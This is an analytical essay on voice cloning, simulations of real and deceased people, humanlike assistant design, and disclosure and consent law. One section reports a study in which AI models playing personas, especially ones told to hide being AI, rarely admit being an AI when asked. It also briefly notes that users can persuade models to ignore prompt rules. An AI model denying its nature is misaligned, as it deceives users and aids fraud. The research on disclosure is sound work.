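In most earlier studies, people were 60 to 80 percent accurate at spotting voice clones, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices, but the listeners still could not tell them from real ones. Asking the system whether it is an AI is also unreliable. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure by Design* that AI systems disclose that they are AI much less often when playing a role, and imitating a particular person is playing a role.

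### Whose voice is it?

Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 304 listeners, who did not know that any of the voices were synthetic. The listeners heard two short clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said "same person" 83.3 percent of the time. The figure was 100 percent for two real clips of one person, 100 percent for two clones of one person, and 11.1 percent for two people the researchers had paired because they sounded alike. Clones of one person therefore sounded consistent with each other, and doubts arose when listeners compared a clone with the original.

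These clones passed as a particular person's voice about twice as often as they passed as human. The comparison is rough, because the two groups had different tasks and one figure is a median while the other is an average. But it suggests that a voice can be recognisable as someone's and still sound synthetic, and that a relative who knows Alexa is talking may still recognise the voice as Grandma's.

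Barrington and colleagues' listeners did not know the speakers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, played pairs of short Mandarin sentences to seventeen people who knew two of the four speakers. The listeners judged whether both sentences came from the same person, and they were correct for 91.7 percent of the pairs of natural recordings and 85.1 percent of the pairs that included a clone. The correct answer for every pair with a clone was "same person", so they accepted clones about as often as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did. Knowing the speaker made no detectable difference to accuracy.

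Listeners rated pairs of voices as less similar when they knew the speakers, with an average of 3.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.93 when they did not. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stricter standards for familiar voices. However, those averages include pairs spoken by two different women, and the two women the listeners knew may have sounded less alike than the ones they did not know. The task is also easier than the one a relative faces, since listeners heard the two clips one after the other, while a daughter has to compare a clone with her memory of her mother's voice.

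Cloned voices lose some of what a relative would remember. In *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used three widely used systems to clone the voices of 86 people who spoke English as a second language. Listeners who did not know the speakers rated the clones as warmer than the originals (2.8 against 2.4 on a five-point scale), more authoritative and more like a customer service agent. The clones also sounded much more like native speakers. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) reports that listeners heard less resemblance between clone and original when the speaker had an accent. Voice-comparison software showed no such gap once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's voice normally varies. A developer who relies on that software could be satisfied with a clone that the speaker's family would think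 sounds wrong.

People can also mistake one person's voice for another's. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. It reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an operating system in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said that she had turned down an offer to voice ChatGPT and that even her closest friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI replied that Sky was another actress speaking in her natural voice, and withdrew it. Researchers at Arizona State University then used software to compare the voices for NPR. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of about 600 actresses' voices were, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's were often closer still. Since the remaining 2 percent is about twelve actresses, the result shows a strong resemblance but is weak evidence of whose voice it was.

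The 11 percent in Barrington and colleagues' study suggests that people rarely confuse two similar voices when they hear them back to back. Sky's listeners were mostly comparing its voice with their memory of Johansson's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reminded them of the film by posting "her" on the day of the demonstration. They may also have recognised a manner of speaking. *Could It Be Her Voice?*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports that Johansson's pitch in a scene from the film varied about as much as that of actors reading naturally, while Siri's varied as little as that of actors told to read flatly. A lively, intimate computer voice was unusual enough in 2024 to remind people of Johansson's character, whoever was speaking.

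### Whether a familiar voice covers for the words or exposes them

Suppose a simulation of a friend gives a bland answer that could have come from any assistant. The answer might pass as hers if it is spoken in her voice, because the listener already hears her and reads her character into it. But her voice might also make the imitation less convincing, because it leads the listener to expect her jokes and her way of arguing, which the answer lacks.

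Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to accept a synthetic voice as real when it sounds like someone familiar. In preliminary results from 120 listeners, described in CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, people recognized 63 percent of clips imitating Donald Trump as synthetic, compared with about 73 percent of those imitating Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. One listener relied on an opinion of what Trump would say, concluding that the speaker must really be Trump because he sounded like an "idiot". With only two voices, though, the gap may just mean that the software imitated Trump better. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), seven people each received a phone call in the cloned voice of a relative or friend. They found the voice highly persuasive, but the calls also appeared to come from a number they trusted.

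Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, tested whether people attribute a familiar person's personality to a character that speaks in that person's voice. Seventeen students first rated their lecturer's personality from memory. They then watched and rated an animated character that spoke for about 14 seconds, once in a clone of the lecturer's voice and once in a clone of a stranger's. If the voice conveyed the lecturer's personality, the students' ratings of the character should have been closer to their ratings of the lecturer when it spoke in the lecturer's voice. In a second study, 65 followers of two social media personalities did the same with clips of about 43 seconds.

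The students did rate the character closer to the lecturer on likeability and agreeableness when it had the lecturer's voice. On likeability, the average distance was 1.96 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.56 with the stranger's voice. Neither effect appeared again in the larger study, where only extraversion showed an effect, with distances of 1.02 and 1.19. Kuch and colleagues tested eight outcomes in that study without correcting for the number of tests. If the outcomes were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about a third of the time.

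The character spoke sentences from a German hearing test to the students and trivia statements to the followers, so nothing it said was typical of the person whose voice it used. A known voice gave these generic words very little of the known person's personality. This is the best available evidence against the idea that a voice can make up for weak content. However, the character had a stiff face that many participants disliked, and people may see no reason why it should share its speaker's personality, just as they don't expect a cartoon donkey to be like the comedian who voices it. A system that introduced itself as the lecturer might have got a different result.

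Participants' comments somewhat favour the view that a person's own voice does not make the imitation pass as that person. Many recognised the voice and then pointed out how it differed from the real one. Only one participant called the voice natural or pleasant when it belonged to someone they knew, while five did when it belonged to someone they didn't know, though these counts are very small.

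In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people and 47 strangers then rated the voices. People who knew the speaker rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Those who knew the speaker also rated a clone higher the more it sounded to them like the real person. They may have had more detail to compare than strangers did. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that brain responses varied more from clip to clip for personally familiar voices than for others, and they interpret this as a sign that people store familiar voices in finer detail.

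In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a broadcasting student's emotional intonation to a clone of the voice of someone the listeners knew. Seventeen listeners recognised happiness more accurately in this voice than in a clone of a stranger's, but they took longer to recognise fear. The study used only one voice of each kind, so the difference may have nothing to do with familiarity.

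The evidence that a known voice raises expectations is all about sound, since it shows only that friends notice when a clone's voice is slightly off. The evidence about words comes from text, where friends complained that the simulation of the Personal Imitation Game's author did not push back as he would have. They would probably have minded this even more in his own voice, but none of these studies compares words that suit a familiar speaker with words that do not.

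### Voices of the dead and of people losing their speech

Mourners know the person being imitated better than almost anyone else, and they may also be the most willing to accept an imitation. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used an online service to build a text chatbot from his dead fiancée Jessica's old messages. He said he knew it wasn't really her, but that his emotions did not match what he knew. Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten grieving people who had used chatbots. Some had used them to simulate the person they had lost, while others had wanted a listener or a friend.

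A simulation like Barbeau's can't pass as the person the way a stranger's voice might on the phone, because the mourner knows the person is dead. It can only feel more or less like talking to them. These cases show that text is sometimes enough for that, but not what a voice would add. Amazon's video doesn't show that either, because reading a children's book aloud leaves little room for saying the wrong thing. A relative's voice may not make people open up. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mogi and colleagues in which people engaged more with a clone of their own voice, and told it more, than with clones of relatives' or strangers' voices.

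Apple introduced Personal Voice in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech, for example through motor neurone disease. The user reads a set of phrases aloud while they still can, and the iPhone makes a clone of their voice that later speaks whatever they type. Because only the voice is synthetic and the words are the person's own, their family has little reason to ask whether they would say such things, and the resemblance depends on whether the voice sounds like them. Typing is slow, though, and may spoil the timing of a joke.

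For someone who speaks through a device, a clone that strangers prefer to the original voice may be a failure. Someone who grew up speaking Polish and gets back a warm American customer service voice has lost part of what made them recognisable, even if every word is clear. *When voices can be cloned* notes that the synthetic voice can become part of how others recognise people who speak this way. Families might then come to hear even an imperfect clone as the person's voice. A simulation lacks this advantage because no person is speaking through it, so the family doesn't hear the person's own words, which could help them accept the new sound.

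### A test that crosses the voice with the words

*Future You* (2025) comes close to the experiment needed to show whether a person's own voice makes an imitation pass as that person. Participants talked to a simulation of their older self through text, a clone of their voice or an animated portrait, and the same language model wrote the replies in every version. But participants could not judge whether the replies were what their older self would say, because they don't yet know that person.

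A better test would use living targets and friends who have known them for years. Each target would answer a set of questions aloud, and the researchers would transcribe the answers word for word. A language model would then rewrite each answer in its default style, keeping the facts and opinions but removing the target's phrasing, humour and way of reacting. Software would speak both versions in a clone of the target's voice and in a clone of the voice of a stranger of the same sex, age and accent. The friends would know that every voice was synthetic and whom the system was imitating. They would rate each answer from 1 to 7 for how much it was like something the target would say.

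The two views make opposite predictions about the generic answers. These invented ratings show the pattern to look for:

| Voice | Faithful words | Generic words, if the voice covers for them | Generic words, if the voice exposes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Target's | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The researchers would work out how much the faithful words gained over the generic ones in the target's voice, and subtract the same gain in the stranger's voice:

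D = (target faithful − target generic) − (stranger faithful − stranger generic)

If the voice makes weak wording less noticeable, D is negative, as in (5.5 − 4.5) − (5.0 − 3.0) = −1. If it makes weak wording more noticeable, D is positive, as in (5.5 − 2.5) − (5.0 − 3.0) = +1. A value near zero would mean that voice and wording contribute separately.

Half a point would be a reasonable effect to look for. If D varied between friends with a standard deviation of 2 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require

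n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 2 / 0.5]² ≈ 126 friends

Each friend should judge a different target, since results from a single target might apply only to that person. Strangers who have read a short profile of the target should also take part. They wouldn't recognize the target's voice, so any effect it had on their ratings would have to come from the sound itself.

The target should also record the generic answers in person. If friends rejected those recordings too, the problem would be the words, and a better voice clone would not help. The researchers should collect ratings after the first answer and again after ten minutes of conversation, because the clips in the studies so far lasted less than a minute. A familiar voice might well make one bland answer believable but make the tenth harder to accept.

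## Whether assistants should sound like someone

After Apple announced its rebuilt Siri in June 2026, an interviewer asked Craig Federighi, the company's software chief, whether people could make it their AI boyfriend or girlfriend. He said absolutely not, because "Siri's 100 percent not into that." According to MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi*, he complained that many chatbots pursue engagement by flattering users, encouraging them to reveal things about themselves, and using what they learn to establish a connection. He wants Siri to tell a user looking for that kind of connection that it is there to help them get things done and learn about the world.

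Federighi objects only to companionship. Apple still gives users a slider to make Siri's voice more expressive, and in Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) he calls Siri "an integral but conversational tool", as opposed to a separate chatbot people visit to "chitchat". The new Siri does have its own app, but he said this was the most natural way for people to return to an earlier conversation. Even his refusal of romance treated Siri as a character, since a tool can't have or lack romantic interest in someone.

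Apple has had less reason than most AI companies to want long conversations, because it earns most of its money from devices and every request to its servers costs it money. But in November 2026, according to MacRumors, it began testing daily limits on Siri AI and other features that run on servers, along with paid upgrades. Selling extra use would give Apple a reason to encourage it.

### The case for a voice with character

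Sesame, an American start-up that builds expressive voices, described a very different goal in a February 2025 research essay. It wanted to achieve "voice presence", a quality that makes spoken exchanges feel real, and to create conversational partners that build trust over time, which Federighi would probably call engagement.

Some academics, cited by Ferrario and colleagues, also argue that humanlike design can support users' autonomy and well-being, and even help people form an identity or recover from trauma. It may draw in people who find formal interfaces intimidating. Studies of chatbots suggest that humanlike cues can increase satisfaction, trust and willingness to use a system, though in some settings they amplify anger or frustrate experienced users.

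The argument about access is the most convincing of these. The older woman who liked hearing Alexa say goodnight would hardly have got the same thing from a settings menu, and she did not have to mistake Alexa for a person to enjoy it. Satisfaction and trust are weaker evidence of a benefit, because a charming persona could raise both without serving the user well.

### Objections to humanlike design and to female voices

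Most of the ethical writing that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed is about risks. Critics fear that humanlike systems deceive people, lead them to rely too much on the systems' answers, and draw them into relationships that a company can exploit. Ferrario and colleagues add that companies gain from the engagement, while users and institutions may bear the harm.

Users are deceived only if they form a false belief, and few of the voice assistant users in the surveys and interviews think that someone is there. The charge of deception is more serious when an automated phone call isn't announced as automated. Critics don't always make such distinctions. According to Ferrario and colleagues, a review of chatbots as therapists by Meadi and colleagues found that deception was raised in 24 percent of the articles, but that the point was not developed in about a fifth of those.

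People can rely too much on a voice assistant without believing it is a person, just as drivers have followed a satnav into a river without thinking it was one. Cohn and colleagues found that a synthetic voice made answers seem slightly more accurate, which would support this point if the finding holds up.

In 2019, UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after Siri's reply at the time to a sexist insult. It argued that assistants with female voices reinforce the idea that women should be obliging, because the assistants obey every order and take abuse politely. UNESCO wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default. Apple did so for English in 2021, when it began asking users to choose a voice.

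This objection applies even if every user knows that Siri is software, because a character can spread a stereotype without anyone believing she is real. In experiments with gendered voices, Nass and his colleagues found that people apply existing stereotypes to machines. They did not test UNESCO's worry that how people talk to Alexa affects how they treat women. Showing that would take a study of users' behaviour towards women before and after a period of living with an assistant.

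### Asking a system whether it is an AI

Another position is that humanlike voices are acceptable as long as people know they are talking to AI. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, took this position in a statement published with the Commission's guidelines on AI transparency. She said the guidelines would help citizens "know when they are interacting with AI" (European Commission, 2026).

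Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, propose that the model itself always disclose that it is an AI when a user directly asks. Labels on a screen are easy to leave out or overlook, and a phone call can't show them. "Are you a human?" would count as a direct question, but "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a woman?" would not, because a system can play those roles without lying about being an AI. They prefer disclosure on request to constant reminders, which would spoil role-play for people who want it.

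To test current systems, the researchers wrote 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of standing instructions, five for a plain assistant and 30 for invented people. They ran each combination ten times in text on six models, for 7,000 cases per model. They also tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, with questions spoken in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 cases. Another model classified the replies and agreed with human readers on 198 of 200. Evasive answers counted as failures to disclose.

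| Standing instruction | Example | How often text models disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models, much less for EVI |
| Persona | Be Jane, a woman aged 20 | Less than half the time for most models |
| Persona that stays in character | Be Jane and never break character | Less often again |
| Persona that hides being an AI | Be Jane and never say you are AI | Less than 1.5 percent of the time for every model |

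Speech had no consistent effect on disclosure. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while EVI did so only in some conditions. Two models are too few to show which pattern is typical, and newer models may behave differently from either.

The researchers then added a line telling the model to disclose that it was an AI whenever anyone asked. In voice, GPT-4o disclosed more often under every kind of instruction, but in text it did so only as a plain assistant. EVI disclosed more often in text and hardly changed in voice. When the researchers told the models to hide that they were AIs, disclosure stayed below 25 percent and was often zero. Developers therefore can't rely on one sentence in a prompt, and Gausen and colleagues recommend training models to disclose, or adding a filter that detects the question and corrects the reply.

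These results are more worrying for simulations of individuals than for assistants. The personas were all people with a name, a sex and an age, and a model told to be a 45-year-old man can only admit to being an AI by contradicting its instructions. Siri's persona is an assistant, so Siri can admit to being an AI and stay in character. Longer descriptions of the invented people reduced disclosure further, though those descriptions also told the model to answer survey questions like an average member of the public, which is close to telling it to pass as human. The prompt in the Personal Imitation Game was far longer and almost entirely about one man. A model with such a prompt would probably deny being an AI unless its makers had trained it not to.

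The test consisted of a single question in English at the start of a conversation, so it can't show how a model would answer after an hour of role-play. Gausen and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure on request doesn't help people who never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. A parent who hears what sounds like their kidnapped child on the phone is unlikely to ask.

### Whether knowing makes a difference

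Disclosing that a voice is artificial is useful only if it changes how people respond to the voice. The evidence is indirect. The studies by Aharoni and Fridlund and by Duffau and her colleagues suggest that people respond differently when they believe they are dealing with a human, so disclosure should weaken some social responses.

People can respond socially to a computer even when they know what it is, as Nass's participants did. Gausen and colleagues also write that speech gives a stronger impression of personhood than text, even when users know the system is artificial. But their citations for this include Pradhan and colleagues' study of older Alexa users, which did not compare speech with text.

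Even perfect disclosure only corrects a mistake about who or what is speaking. Joshua Barbeau knew his chatbot was not his dead fiancée, and it still moved him. People who worry about attachment will want limits on what the character does, such as Siri's refusal of romance, while those who worry about obedient female voices will want a different character. Disclosure helps most against fraud, where the harm depends on the victim not knowing who or what is speaking.

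### Whose consent a simulation needs

Unlike Siri, a simulation of a real person imitates someone who might object to it. The obvious requirement is that person's consent, which Wellyanto and colleagues had because they simulated their lead author. But an impersonator doesn't need the person's cooperation. Wellyanto and colleagues' system needed no special hardware, and someone who had the person's messages could guess at what to put in the personality test and the autobiography. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a procedure like the one for copyright complaints, in which people could demand the removal of unauthorised simulations of themselves.

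Consent also has to cover what the simulation may do. A person might let it chat with friends in a game, but not accept a job or lend money. Wellyanto and colleagues would let it act alone only when little is at stake, and require that person's approval for financial or legal commitments. They add that instructions in the prompt can't enforce this because users can persuade a model to ignore them, so they would have separate software check each action.

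A person who has died can no longer approve a simulation of themselves or withdraw consent. Their family can speak for them, but relatives may disagree, and the one who most wants the simulation is poorly placed to judge whether the dead person would have wanted it. Jessica, Barbeau's fiancée, wrote her messages to him, not for use in a chatbot. The best evidence would be a decision the person made while alive, which should specify whether the simulation may exist, who may talk to it and for how long. For example, a parent may agree to leave a simulated voice for one grieving child without agreeing to a service that anyone can call.

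The hardest problem is how to treat the other people in the archive. In the lead author's archive, his correspondents wrote about 265,000 of the messages. None of them had explicitly consented, and some had since died. Wellyanto and colleagues removed names, kept the messages out of any model's training, and had someone watch every game for leaks, and none occurred. But without names, the simulation can't mention mutual friends, so it reproduces less of what the target would remember.

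The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A friend who sends a secret in a private chat accepts that the recipient will read and perhaps remember it, but not that software will search it ten years later.

### ChatGPT and Apple Messages

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search a user's Apple Messages, summarise conversations, and draft and send replies. The plugin gives ChatGPT access to the kind of archive needed to simulate a person, though it isn't meant to imitate anyone. The person who installs it has to approve the access, but *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) points out that the other people in the conversations do not, even though years of their messages become searchable.

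OpenAI told Fortune that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when a user's request requires it, and does not automatically upload or index the message history. These limits protect the user better than the person they are messaging, who can't check any of them. The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout called the comparison "a little too strong", because spyware works without the user's permission, but he agreed that the plugin brings significant risk to a channel people had considered secure.

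Richardson's distinction is correct for the person who owns the Mac. The comparison is closer for everyone else in the conversation, since software reads what they wrote without their permission or knowledge. They have always risked a friend forwarding a message or showing someone a screenshot. Sataua reports Walsh's reply that a screenshot breaks one person's trust, while the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. The scale also differs, because a friend who takes a screenshot has chosen one message, while ChatGPT can search all of them.

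The plugin can also leave people unsure who is writing to them. Users normally approve each message before it is sent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that they can turn this off, and that OpenAI acknowledges certain tasks can disable the approval prompt. ChatGPT may then write and send a reply under a friend's name without the friend seeing it. Martin Shelton writes in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* that people don't always know whether someone they are talking to has let a chatbot into the conversation.

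Wellyanto and colleagues argue that messaging services should handle consent, because only they can notify the other person, record a refusal for a particular conversation, and withdraw access later. But OpenAI didn't need Apple's cooperation, because the Mac stores messages on its own disk, where any program with the right permissions can read them. Apple would have to restrict access to that local copy before it could enforce anyone's refusal.

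Requiring consent from everyone in an archive would rule out almost every simulation built from private chats, since some correspondents will be dead or out of reach. Using only the simulated person's own messages would help, but those messages repeat other people's secrets, and a model can't learn how someone reacts without seeing what they were reacting to. It seems reasonable, at a minimum, to notify living correspondents and give them the right to have their conversations left out. That may be enough for a simulation that only the simulated person will use, but one that talks to strangers should need more.

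### The law

The European Union has the most general disclosure rule, Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that date. The EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and later, which led some businesses to assume that it had delayed the whole Act.

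Under the article's first paragraph, companies that provide chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the test in the Commission's guidelines is whether it would be obvious to an average member of the system's intended audience, so a children's toy needs a clearer notice than a programming tool. The notice must appear in the interface at first contact. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "agent" is not enough.

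This differs from what Gausen and colleagues propose. A notice at first contact reaches people who would never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't stop the model from claiming to be human later. A simulation that could pass as a real person needs both the notice and a rule against claiming to be human.

Two other parts of Article 50 affect voice clones. Providers must put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must label it, and the definition includes audio that closely resembles a real person and would seem authentic. The Act doesn't treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so a man who clones his late mother's voice at home doesn't have to label it. The company whose software he uses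 must still mark the audio.

An assistant that infers a user's mood from tone of voice may also be covered by a rule that requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking these transparency rules at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can comply with Article 50, which covers labelling, without asking the person whose voice it copies. Consent comes under other laws, chiefly the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It exempts what people do with their own correspondence at home. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this exemption puts such use outside the regulation but doesn't permit it, and they doubt it would cover a research project like theirs. The GDPR also doesn't protect the dead, although member states can pass their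 own rules for them.

California's companion chatbot law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and to remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours. The version signed in October 2025 exempts stand-alone smart speakers whose assistants neither sustain a relationship over many interactions nor tend to produce emotional responses in users. This exemption is close to Federighi's distinction between a helper and a companion. A speaker that said goodnight to a lonely user every evening might not qualify for it.

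China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on humanlike AI services published in December 2025. Providers would have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them after two hours of continuous use, and stop simulating elderly users' relatives. Banning these simulations would protect people who might be easy to confuse or defraud, but it would also prevent an elderly widow from choosing to hear a simulation of her late husband's voice.

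In the United States, legal protection for a person's voice depends mostly on the state. A federal appeals court, applying California law, ruled for the singer Bette Midler in 1988 after Ford's advertising agency hired someone to imitate her in a commercial. Tennessee has protected everyone's voice, famous or not, since July 2024, including against simulations. California requires an estate's consent for some digital replicas of the dead, but only if the person's voice or likeness had commercial value, which leaves out most families. These laws were a response to copied voices and faces, and most of them probably don't cover a text simulation that reproduces only someone's jokes and phrasing.
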